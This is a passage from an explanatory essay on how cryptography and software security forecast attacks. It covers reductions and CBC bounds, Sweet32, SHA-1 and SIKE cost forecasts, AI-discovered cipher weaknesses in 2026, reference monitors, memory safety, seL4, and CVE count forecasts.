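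This works for any deterministic cipher, however strong it is otherwise, including ones nobody has designed yet. It also corresponds to a real weakness, because if the investor only sends "buy" or "sell", an eavesdropper can see which orders are the same. Secure encryption must therefore include something that changes each time, such as fresh random bits or a counter. Bellare and Rogaway note that this contradicts the popular idea of encryption as a fixed code.

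### A reduction, step by step

To show that a scheme is secure, a cryptographer has to rule out every efficient attack. The usual method is a reduction, a proof that any successful attacker could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard.

Goldwasser and Micali based their encryption scheme on a problem about square numbers. Let n be the product of two large primes. A number is a square modulo n if it is the remainder when some whole number's square is divided by n. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily recognise such numbers. For numbers that pass a certain preliminary test, nobody knows an efficient way to do this without the primes. The sender encrypts each 0 as a randomly chosen square and each 1 as a randomly chosen non-square, all of which pass the test. The receiver, who knows the primes, can tell them apart.

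Now suppose an attacker can distinguish encryptions of two particular messages, meaning the attacker outputs 1 more often for one than for the other. The reduction turns this attacker into a program that recognises squares.

1. List the messages that lead from one to the other by changing a single bit at a time. If the two messages differ in 50 bits, this takes 50 steps.
2. Encrypt every message on the list many times, and record how often the attacker outputs 1 for each. If the rates for the first and last messages differ by 0.5, at least one step must account for a difference of 0.01 or more.
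3. Take the two neighbouring messages at that step, which differ in one bit. Encrypt the bits they share as usual, and in the remaining position put the number that the program is supposed to classify.
4. Give the result to the attacker. If the number is a square, this is a valid encryption of the neighbour with a 0 in that position, and otherwise it is a valid encryption of the other neighbour. The attacker's output therefore reveals whether the number is a square slightly more often than a random guess would.

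Goldwasser and Micali proved that if an efficient attacker exists, so does an efficient program that does better than chance at recognising squares. They assumed that no such program exists. They needed an assumption because complexity theorists could not prove that problems of this kind are hard, but some problems in number theory had resisted mathematicians for centuries.

The proof replaces an open-ended question about attackers with a question about one mathematical problem, which people can study even if they have no interest in the encryption scheme. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, teach this to students as a "win-win" in which either the scheme is secure or somebody makes progress on the hard problem. Cryptographers have had to abandon some hardness assumptions, but when an assumption is broken, they at least know which proofs no longer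 apply.

### From theorems to gigabytes

The 1984 theorem implies that an attacker's work eventually grows faster than any polynomial in the key's length, but it doesn't tell an engineer how long a key to use or when to replace it. Bellare and colleagues wanted explicit numbers, so they took methods already in wide use and calculated the attacker's advantage as a function of the time, queries and data available.

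Most of those methods rely on a block cipher, which scrambles a block of n bits under a secret key. To encrypt a longer message, software applies the cipher repeatedly according to a rule called a mode. In cipher block chaining (CBC), software combines each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext before scrambling it. It combines the first block with random bits, so the same message encrypts differently each time.

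CBC leaks information when two blocks of ciphertext happen to match. A block cipher never turns two different inputs into the same output under one key, so a match means that the inputs were also the same. From this an eavesdropper can work out exactly which bits differ between the two corresponding blocks of the message. Among q blocks there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of about 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of matches is roughly

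q² / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

Bellare and colleagues proved that an attacker's advantage against CBC is at most about twice this number, plus a term for any weakness in the block cipher. They also showed that an attack comes within a constant factor of this limit. This matters for prediction because an upper limit alone could be far too pessimistic.

With 64-bit blocks, q = 2³² blocks (about four billion) hold 32 gigabytes of data. The expected number of matches is 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁵, or one half, and the probability of at least one match is about 39%. With the same number of 128-bit blocks, the expected number is 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁶⁵, which is less than one in ten billion billion. Matches only become likely at around 256 exabytes, so doubling the block length increases the safe amount of data several billion times.

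An engineer limited to 64-bit blocks can use the same formula to decide how often to change the key. If the key changes after every megabyte, two computers could exchange about a petabyte before matches became a serious risk. Schneider wanted security laws that would allow this kind of calculation in advance.

### Sweet32

Bellare and colleagues first published their bound in 1997. In 2011 Phillip Rogaway, a co-author, warned that software using 64-bit blocks needed to change keys fairly often, but many systems didn't. Practitioners dismissed the danger because an attacker would have to know part of the text already and would learn only a few secret bits per gigabyte. Guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) described 2ⁿᐟ² blocks per key as safe, although the chance of a match reaches 39% at that point.

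Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, then demonstrated Sweet32, an attack on ciphers with 64-bit blocks. They recovered a secret login cookie from a web connection encrypted with 3DES and a password sent through a virtual private network encrypted with Blowfish. Each attack needed about 785 gigabytes of traffic, which took 38 hours to collect for 3DES and 19 hours for Blowfish. The formula predicts a few hundred matches in that much traffic. The attack needs many matches because a match is useful only if it pairs a secret block with a block the attacker already knows.

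They found that 1–2% of secure web connections used 3DES, and estimated that at least 0.6% of all such connections were vulnerable. After they disclosed the attack, makers of browsers and other software began to restrict 64-bit ciphers or limit the data sent under one key.

The theory had correctly predicted nineteen years earlier how much data would make CBC unsafe. It didn't establish whether anyone could turn the leak into a useful attack, and advantage is a poor measure of damage. Counter mode, another common mode, loses its guarantee at about the same point, but an eavesdropper has to do much more work to recover any text from it.

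The bound also meets most of the demands of the four questions for a claimed law. It relates a defence (CBC with a good block cipher) to a policy (confidentiality) and a class of attacks (anything an attacker can do with q blocks and a given amount of time), and it gives a number before the experiment. If someone broke a real system with far less data, the theorem would still be true, but either the block cipher would be weak or the system would differ from the one in the proof, a mismatch that has caused a lot of trouble.

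### Attacks that the proofs left out

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes are the best-known critics of "provable security". In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), they argued that presenting security as theorems and proofs often produces confusing and misleading papers. In a survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they say they would prefer the word "argument" to "proof", because "proof" suggests complete certainty and discourages non-specialists from asking questions. They also collect cases in which a system with a security proof turned out to be insecure.

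In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that the method Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key was secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke the method on all Bluetooth implementations, with a 25% chance of success per attempt. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and then check that nobody has tampered with them. Lindell's model assumed that this check covered both coordinates, but the real protocol checked only one.

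Sometimes the model describes the system correctly but assumes too weak an attacker. In the standard game, an attacker submits a complete message and then receives its ciphertext. A smart card may instead encrypt one block at a time and return each result before the next block arrives. Joux, Martinet and Valette showed that CBC is insecure against an attacker who can choose each block after seeing the previous result, even though it is provably secure in the standard game. Most classic definitions also consider only one user. A one-in-a-million risk to each user may be too high, because an attacker who can try the same attack on ten million users with little extra work should expect about ten successes.

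Side channels are a more general problem. A side channel is information that leaks from the way a system operates, such as the time it takes, the power it uses or the error messages it returns. The game for chosen-plaintext attacks gives the attacker only ciphertexts, so a proof based on it doesn't cover attacks that use these leaks.

The CBC encryption in TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, was twice proved secure and then attacked in a way the proof did not cover. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined CBC with an authentication code (a tag that reveals tampering) was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His model left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. In 2003 Canvel and colleagues recovered text from TLS by detecting whether a computer had rejected an altered message because of its padding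 or its tag. The designers of the next version, released in 2006, made the two cases take almost the same time and judged the remaining difference too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved this version secure, on the condition that a rejection does not reveal its cause. Two years later AlFardan and Paterson recovered text by measuring the remaining difference in time. The 2018 version of TLS dropped CBC.

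Some cryptographers have tried to bring side channels into the definitions. Their theorems typically assume a limit on the leak, for example that the attacker learns no more than half the bits of a key. Koblitz and Menezes reply that nobody can guarantee such a limit, because it depends on how the device is built and how close the attacker can get to it. They think engineers have to deal with each leak separately. Even then, adding dummy operations to make a device's timing less informative can help an attacker who deliberately causes faults, since a fault during a dummy operation doesn't change the result.

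Simplified models can still be useful. Herley and van Oorschot mention the physicist's assumption that objects fall in a vacuum, which is accurate enough for a brick but badly wrong for a feather. People learned where that assumption works by measuring, and measurement is also how they learn whether a model of TLS that ignores timing is accurate enough.

Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs help direct this kind of testing. A proof rules out some categories of attack, so testers can spend their time on the others and on the proof's assumptions. They add that attackers benefit in the same way. Herley and van Oorschot similarly hold that a proof concentrates doubt on its assumptions, and the two TLS proofs show why it matters to state them. Krawczyk's assurance gave users no reason to worry about padding, whereas Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton warned that their result might not hold if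 a computer's response revealed why it had rejected a message. The 2013 attack exploited that kind of response.

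## How cryptography forecasts the cost of attacks

A reduction ties a system's security to the difficulty of a mathematical problem, but cryptographers still have to estimate how difficult that problem is. Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, for example, fails if an attacker can factor n, the product of two primes. Nobody has proved how large n must be to prevent this. To choose a key length, cryptographers estimate what the best known attack would cost today and forecast how quickly that cost will fall.

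A hardness assumption is therefore open to public challenge. Designers name a problem they think nobody can solve in a reasonable time, and anyone may try to prove them wrong, sometimes for a cash prize. Confidence in the assumption grows with the number of capable people who have tried and failed, but a single success refutes it. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) called the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and warned that AI-powered mathematics might break them.

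### From an algorithm to a key length

A forecast starts with the number of operations in the best known algorithm. The simplest way to factor n is to try dividing it by every number up to its square root. If n has 1,024 bits, that takes up to 2⁵¹² divisions, and doubling the length of n squares the work. For decades the best published method for large numbers has been the number field sieve, which takes roughly

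exp(1.92 × (ln n)¹ᐟ³ × (ln ln n)²ᐟ³) operations.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so ln n is proportional to the key's length in bits. Mainly because of the cube root, a designer has to make a key of 1,024 or 2,048 bits about five times longer to double the exponent. Mathematicians call this growth subexponential, because the work rises faster than any fixed power of the key's length but much more slowly than with trial division.

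The formula gives about 2⁸⁷ operations for factoring a 1,024-bit number and 2¹¹⁷ for a 2,048-bit number, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about a billion. Because the formula leaves out smaller terms that matter in practice, engineers trust the ratio more than either total, and can measure the work of factoring a smaller number and scale it up. The work grows slowly with key length, which is also why RSA needs keys of thousands of bits when 128 are enough for a good block cipher.

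The forecaster must then price the hardware and guess how prices and algorithms will change. The hash function SHA-1 is a good test of such forecasts, because someone published the whole calculation years before anyone carried out the attack.

### SHA-1: a forecast in dollars

SHA-1 turns a message of any length into a 160-bit value called a hash. Digital signature software signs the hash instead of the full message. If an attacker finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Random search takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts, because a match among random 160-bit values becomes likely at that point. In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang found a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, and Marc Stevens later reduced this to about 2⁶⁰ or 2⁶¹.

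Jesse Walker of Intel worked out in 2012 what Stevens's attack would cost. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, reprinted the calculation. (Schneier is not the Fred Schneider who proposed security laws.)

1. Computing SHA-1 once takes about 2¹⁴ processor cycles, so 2⁶⁰ computations take 2⁷⁴ cycles.
2. A server with 32 cores, each running 2³¹ cycles a second, completes about 2⁶¹ cycles in a year. The attack therefore needs 2¹³, or about 8,000, server-years.
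3. Amazon rents out a server for about $0.04 an hour, or $350 a year, which puts the attack at about $2.77 million.
4. If rents stay the same and processors double in power every 18 months, the cost falls to a quarter every three years.

Walker concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and that a university research project could afford one by 2021. The table compares the forecast with later figures. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 are interpolated using Walker's rule.

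| Year | Walker's forecast | Later estimate or result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–120,000 (projected) |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | $100,000–500,000 (first collision) |
| 2018 | $173,000 | |
| 2020 | about $69,000 | $11,000 (improved attack) |
| 2021 | $43,000 | |

*The first collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, announced the 2017 result, which took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics processor (GPU) time, spread over many machines. ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* puts the price at $110,000. In the mailing-list thread *Google announces practical SHA-1 collision attack*, Steward (2017) quotes about $500,000 at Amazon's normal prices and $100,000 at its discounted "spot" prices. Steward also quotes another participant, who suspected that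 both figures left out the first phase of the attack. Walker's line passes through the middle of this range, and Schneier (2017), in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, called the estimate "pretty accurate".

Some of that accuracy was luck, because several errors nearly cancelled out. One commenter on the 2012 post calculated that a current Intel chip needed only about 2⁸ cycles to compute SHA-1, which would make Walker's estimate around 64 times too high. Another objected that the server Amazon rented for $0.04 was about ten times less powerful than the one Walker described. The real attack also took the equivalent of just over 2⁶³ computations, eight or nine times more than Walker had allowed, partly because GPUs ran it less efficiently.

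The choice of hardware can matter as much as the trend. Walker priced only ordinary processors and warned that GPUs or custom chips would make the danger more urgent. In 2015 Stevens and colleagues ran part of the attack on GPUs and projected a total cost of $75,000 to $120,000, well below Walker's figure for that year. *On the Cost of ASIC Hardware Crackers* later examined the cost of building a cluster of custom chips for such attacks.

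Stevens and colleagues recount that the 2015 projection almost immediately led an industry group that sets rules for website certificates to drop a proposal to keep issuing them with SHA-1. The group acted on the forecast alone, more than a year before anyone produced a collision.

By 2020 the attack itself had improved. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different openings and then computes endings that give both messages the same hash. This is harder than an ordinary collision but much more useful for forgery. They used it to create a pair of keys that would let an attacker impersonate someone else in PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email. They rented 900 GPUs for two months for $75,000 and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000.

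They also cut the work for an ordinary collision by a factor of about 11, which lowered its cost to $11,000. With the 2017 method, it would have cost about $125,000 on the same rented hardware, well above Walker's projection. Walker had mentioned that better cryptanalysis would lower the cost but didn't estimate by how much, and there is no equivalent of Moore's law for predicting progress in cryptanalysis.

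### SIKE: a forecast that failed

A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor numbers fast enough to break RSA, so NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements that should resist such a machine. SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, was a candidate. Its underlying scheme, SIDH, dates from 2011, and NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its process on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*).

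In SIDH, each side's secret is a map from one elliptic curve to another. The best general attack using an ordinary computer took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of a large prime. SIKE's smallest proposed version used a 434-bit prime, so the attack would take about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. Researchers had found faster attacks, but only on versions with unusual parameters or on SIDH with reused keys, and SIKE was designed to make reusing keys safe.

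At the end of July, Castryck and Decru posted an attack that broke this version in about an hour on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that their program also took less than five minutes to solve a smaller challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

In SIDH, each side has to publish where its secret map sends certain points, because the other side needs this to finish the calculation. The general attack ignored this information. Castryck and Decru's attack combined it with an existing theorem about products of elliptic curves to recover the secret without the huge search on which the old estimate was based.

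Longer keys would not have made SIKE secure. By the old estimate, attacking its largest version, which used a 751-bit prime, should have been about 2⁷⁹ times harder than attacking its smallest. According to Sutherland, the attack time actually rose from under an hour to about 20 hours. That estimate was wrong by far more than any error in the hardware prices for SHA-1.

Older systems had failed just as suddenly. In 2004 the MD5CRK project was searching by brute force for a collision in MD5, another hash function. It stopped when Wang's team found collisions with a new technique. Wang's 2005 attack on SHA-1 was also a surprise, and Walker could make the forecast only because that attack was already known. Forecasters can follow a known method as people improve it, but they had no such method to follow for SIKE.

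### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One was on AES, the most widely used block cipher. AES-128 scrambles each block in ten rounds, and the attack works only against a seven-round version. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than an earlier one but still needs an impractical amount of chosen text. AES has extra rounds to protect it against this kind of gradual progress.

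The other attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. The model found a symmetry that experts had missed. The model took 60 hours to halve HAWK's key strength, according to *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026). Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it reduces the attacker's work to roughly its square root. On HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, the attack recovered a key in under four hours on a 96-core server. Neither result threatened systems in use.

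Constantin also reports that each discovery cost about $100,000, close to some estimates for the 2017 SHA-1 collision. The SHA-1 money paid for computation whose outcome people could predict, whereas these discoveries required new ideas. If AI lets people buy new ideas, forecasters may eventually be able to estimate the cost of finding them too. But they would need to know how many searches fail, and two successes aren't enough to estimate that.

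Later findings were more serious but came with far less detail. On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tsai (2026) collected reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, while British officials saw "no immediate threat".

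On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

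They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also did not estimate how many operations an attack would take, so outsiders cannot repeat Walker's calculation. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. A forecast would need to specify how much computing power is enough.

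Another weakness of these forecasts is that the "best known attack" means only the best one the forecaster knows about. Stevens and colleagues mention Flame, espionage software discovered in 2012, whose makers had forged a signature using an attack on MD5 that was secret at the time. Public estimates can therefore be too high even when the arithmetic is right.

### Whether to slow the research

The joint statement did not mention a pause either, although the New York Times had reported two days earlier that the NSA had asked for one. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA wanted both companies to stop this work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether all the companies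 complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, so that defenders have time to assess them and respond, but should not slow the research itself. Cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and mathematical discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

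The history of SIKE supports this argument. Two academics published their attack, which broke the scheme before NIST had made it a standard. RSA is a harder case because so many systems already use it, and an attack stolen before they switch could do great damage. Restricting access to the findings addresses that risk more directly than stopping the search. A pause would also leave defenders relying on cost estimates that they have reason to think are outdated.

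### What a safety margin can cover

Forecasts of attack costs are reliable while people are improving a known algorithm and hardware is getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate. An engineer can then add a margin, such as a longer key or extra rounds, and estimate how many years it will last. But these forecasts can't predict when someone will find a new way to attack a scheme. SIDH, the scheme underlying SIKE, went 11 years before anyone found a serious attack, so the absence of known attacks during that time was poor evidence that none existed.

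The best protection against a new idea for an attack is being able to replace the algorithm quickly. In its December advice, the NSA recommends this "cryptographic agility" and says systems should have enough memory and processing power to run algorithms that nobody has chosen yet. It warns that this is hardest for code built into devices, where replacing an algorithm can mean replacing the hardware.

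## How software security rules out bug classes and forecasts the rest

Software engineers work with millions of lines of code that contain an unknown number of mistakes. Unlike cryptographers, they seldom have one hard problem whose difficulty they can measure. Sometimes they can show that a program has an invariant, a property that holds for every input, and can then predict that a whole class of attacks will fail. For everything else, they rely on statistics about how many vulnerabilities have been found and how many of them have been used in attacks.

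### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved the theorem that the National Academies later applied to firewalls and phishing. It covers any reference monitor that follows a program one step at a time and halts it if the next step would break the policy. The parts of an operating system that check file permissions work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and nothing else, which limits it in three ways:

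- It has to judge each run of the program separately, because it has no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances.
- It can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will put it right, because the program might stop before then.
- If it is going to reject a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that fits within these limits a safety property, which requires that some identifiable bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this by tracking only whether the program has read a file. Designers of AI agents have begun to put similar monitors between a model and its tools.

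Many reasonable policies are not safety properties. "Everyone eventually gets a turn on the computer" isn't one, because however long somebody has waited, their turn could still come. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is one, because the violation happens at a definite moment. (A monitor may still be unable to enforce it, since halting a program doesn't stop the clock.)

The theorem also rules out exact control of information flow, meaning what an observer can infer about a secret. Suppose a program tests whether a secret number is 7, finds that it is, and prints nothing. An observer can infer the secret if the program would have printed a message for every other number, but learns nothing if the program never prints. A monitor can't tell these two programs apart, because they take the same steps in this run and differ only in what they would have done with a different secret.

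A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, such as the rule against sending messages after reading a file, but it will also block harmless messages. Schneider later pointed out that a designer who knows the theorem can see this trade-off before building anything. The theorem applies only to monitors that respond by halting the program. A monitor that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

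A monitor can easily check whether Alice may read a file now, but determining whether she could ever gain access is much harder because users can pass rights to one another and create new files and accounts. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They described a system as a table of who has which rights over what, and a set of commands that change the table when certain rights are present.

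These commands can imitate any computer, with rights in the table representing the contents of its memory. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the commands so that a particular right would reach a new place in the table only if the imitated computer finished its calculation. An algorithm that could predict every leak of rights could therefore also predict whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

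Their result rules out an algorithm that works for every system, but it may still be possible to find the answer for a particular one. If each command makes only one change to the table, for example, an algorithm can always find the answer, although it may take a very long time. So a designer who wants to predict who could gain access has to restrict what the commands can do.

### Removing a whole class of bugs

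Schneider's theorem doesn't apply to compilers, because they examine a program's text before it runs and can reason about everything it might do. Memory safety is the most successful use of this ability. In C and C++, the languages of most older system software, a mistake can let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or keep using memory it has released. An attacker who can influence what is written there may be able to take control of the program. The compiler for a memory-safe language such as Rust rejects code that could misuse memory in these ways, and adds run-time checks for cases it can't settle in advance. It also rejects some harmless code, as an overly strict monitor does.

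Google's figures for Android show the effect in a large project. In 2019, memory-safety bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. The Android team then moved most of its new code to memory-safe languages, and the share fell to 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall over that period only because other bugs became more common.

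The team did this without rewriting most of the old code. Google's engineers explained in 2024 that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, because people have had longer to find and fix mistakes in old code. They estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If a team stops adding unsafe code, memory-safety bugs should therefore decline steeply even though millions of lines of C and C++ remain in use. The forecast combines an invariant for new code with a statistical estimate for old code.

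Rust's guarantee doesn't fully cover passages that programmers mark as "unsafe" to switch off some of the compiler's checks. By 2025 Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google reported one memory-safety vulnerability. It was in an unsafe passage, and the team fixed it before release. Android's C and C++ code had about 1,000 such vulnerabilities per million lines. Rust doesn't prevent other kinds of mistake, such as forgetting to check a user's permissions. But its guarantee doesn't depend on attackers' skill or tools, so a better bug-finding tool will find more of the old mistakes in C without making safe Rust code any less safe.

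### A kernel with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart and controls their access to memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what a mathematical specification says they should. It follows that no input can cause a buffer overflow in that code, or any other behaviour that the specification doesn't allow. The proof took about 20 person-years, and a computer checked every step. Testing and ordinary use had revealed 16 bugs in the C code, and the work on the proof revealed another 144.

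In 2013 the team also proved that a suitably configured seL4 prevents information from flowing between programs that should be separate. No monitor of the kind Schneider studied could enforce this policy exactly, but a proof can establish it because a proof covers all possible runs at once.

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, and the boot code worked correctly. Together with the kernel, these belong to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. A later proof about the compiled program removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

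The seL4 proofs assumed that the processor followed its specification, and the one about information flow explicitly excluded leaks through timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that use the timing of a processor's operations to recover data that a program is not allowed to read. As with TLS, the attacks exploited something the mathematical model left out, so they did not contradict the proofs.

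### Recording vulnerabilities and scoring them

Very little software has a proof like seL4's, so most defenders depend on records of what has gone wrong elsewhere. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed vulnerability, and people also call the entries CVEs. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) sorts the underlying mistakes into types, such as using memory after freeing it, but neither system predicts anything by itself.

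The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), makes forecasts that anyone can test. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* describes an EPSS score as a modelled probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. If the scores are accurate, attackers should exploit about 100 of every 1,000 vulnerabilities scored at 10% in that period. The test is less reliable when attacks go unnoticed, because those vulnerabilities are counted as unexploited.

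### Does finding bugs use them up?

If a program contains a fixed stock of vulnerabilities, fixing them should leave fewer to find, and the rate of discovery should fall predictably. Eric Rescorla tested this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) and found little evidence that discovery was slowing in the operating systems he examined. He concluded that if the stock hardly shrinks, attackers would probably never have found the particular bug that a researcher reports, so publishing it may help them more than it helps users.

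*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Ozment and Schechter, used better data. They traced vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security, over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. They worked out when programmers had introduced each one, so they could separate old code from new. About 62% of the vulnerabilities reported during the study were already in the code when it began. People reported these at a declining rate, but the decline was slow, and the median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years.

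Ozment and Schechter make the stronger case, because a steady supply of bugs in new code can hide a decline in the number left in old code. Google's figures for Android also support their conclusion. But they studied OpenBSD, whose developers audit their code unusually carefully, so the bugs in other projects' old code may run out more slowly.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much each further discovery costs. Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. If each input triggers a certain bug with probability p, then n inputs will find the bug with probability

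1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is about 63% when n = 1/p. Suppose a program has one bug with p = 1/1,000, another with p = 1/2,000, another with p = 1/4,000, and so on. Each of these takes about twice as many inputs to find as the one before. With twice as many machines, a team can find the same bugs in half the time, but in the original time it will find only about one more. To find ten more, a team with ten machines would need 10 × 2¹⁰, or about 10,000.

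Böhme and Falk ran experiments on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Finding linearly more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines. The exact amount of fuzzing needed to find the next bug depends on how the probabilities of finding each bug are spread, but defenders can use the result to estimate roughly when more fuzzing will stop being worthwhile.

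This forecast assumes that everyone keeps using the same fuzzer, because a different method gives each bug a different probability of discovery. Mozilla had been fuzzing Firefox for well over a decade when Anthropic's models began to examine the code. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that the models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in version 148, and that a newer model then found 271 old bugs that it fixed in version 150. So a falling rate of discovery may only mean that one method has found most of the bugs it can reach. Similarly, in cryptography, a new idea made years of estimates about SIKE irrelevant.

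### The forecast for 2026

In February 2026 FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). FIRST had reason to be confident in its method, which was off by only 7.48% for 2025.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by 13 November. A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. With seven weeks of the year left, the count was already about two thirds above FIRST's median forecast.

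Each end of the interval differs from the median by a factor of 1.98, so FIRST evidently considered a total of twice the median about as likely as a total of half the median. If the model's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the forecast implies about a one-in-ten chance of a total above 100,000.

At an even pace, FIRST's median forecast works out to about 19,500 CVEs by the end of April. Gamblin counted 20,293, so the forecast was still accurate to within about 4%. (Gamblin reported that publications were running 46% ahead of FIRST's forecast, but used a forecast of 43,757 for the year, well below the median FIRST announced.) The pace then rose sharply. The US government's vulnerability database held 45,207 entries for the year by late July, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026). The table combines that figure with Gamblin's count and CVE.ICU's. These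 counts come from different trackers, so the rates are approximate.

| Period in 2026 | New CVEs | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 30 April | 20,293 | 169 |
| 1 May to 27 July | 24,914 | 283 |
| 28 July to 13 November | 52,457 | 481 |

If the latest rate continues, the year will end with about 121,000 vulnerabilities, slightly above the top of FIRST's interval. One narrow miss would not discredit the method, because a single year can't show whether 90% intervals contain the true count 90% of the time. But the interval was wide, with its top almost four times its bottom, and a company that staffed for the median forecast would have far too few people.

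Newer data did not help much. In May, Gamblin retrained a model on all data through April and projected 65,632 CVEs for the year, including 5,499 in August. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google counted 10,740 in August. Gamblin had warned that the projection assumed no change in how people publish vulnerabilities.

The reasons for the growth also changed during the year. In the first four months, it came largely from better record-keeping. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, issued 4,313 CVEs in that period, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was assigning identifiers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. Gamblin estimated that AI had discovered less than 1% of the flaws, but expected AI to become important in the second half of the year.

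By November, VulnCheck's Josh Bressers was telling reporters that AI-assisted searching drove "a majority of what we're seeing". This is a judgement rather than a count. VulnCheck could credit only 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and it attributes the rest of the AI-driven growth to many researchers and companies using AI tools. Bressers is probably right, because Gamblin expected GitHub's backlog to run out, and better record-keeping alone would be unlikely to almost triple the daily rate. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, also blamed a wave of reports largely on researchers with AI tools. In October, curl began handling all but the most serious reports in public so more people could help.

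Statistical forecasts of this kind extrapolate from the past behaviour of people who look for bugs, so FIRST's model could not account for the much better tools they were about to get.

### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

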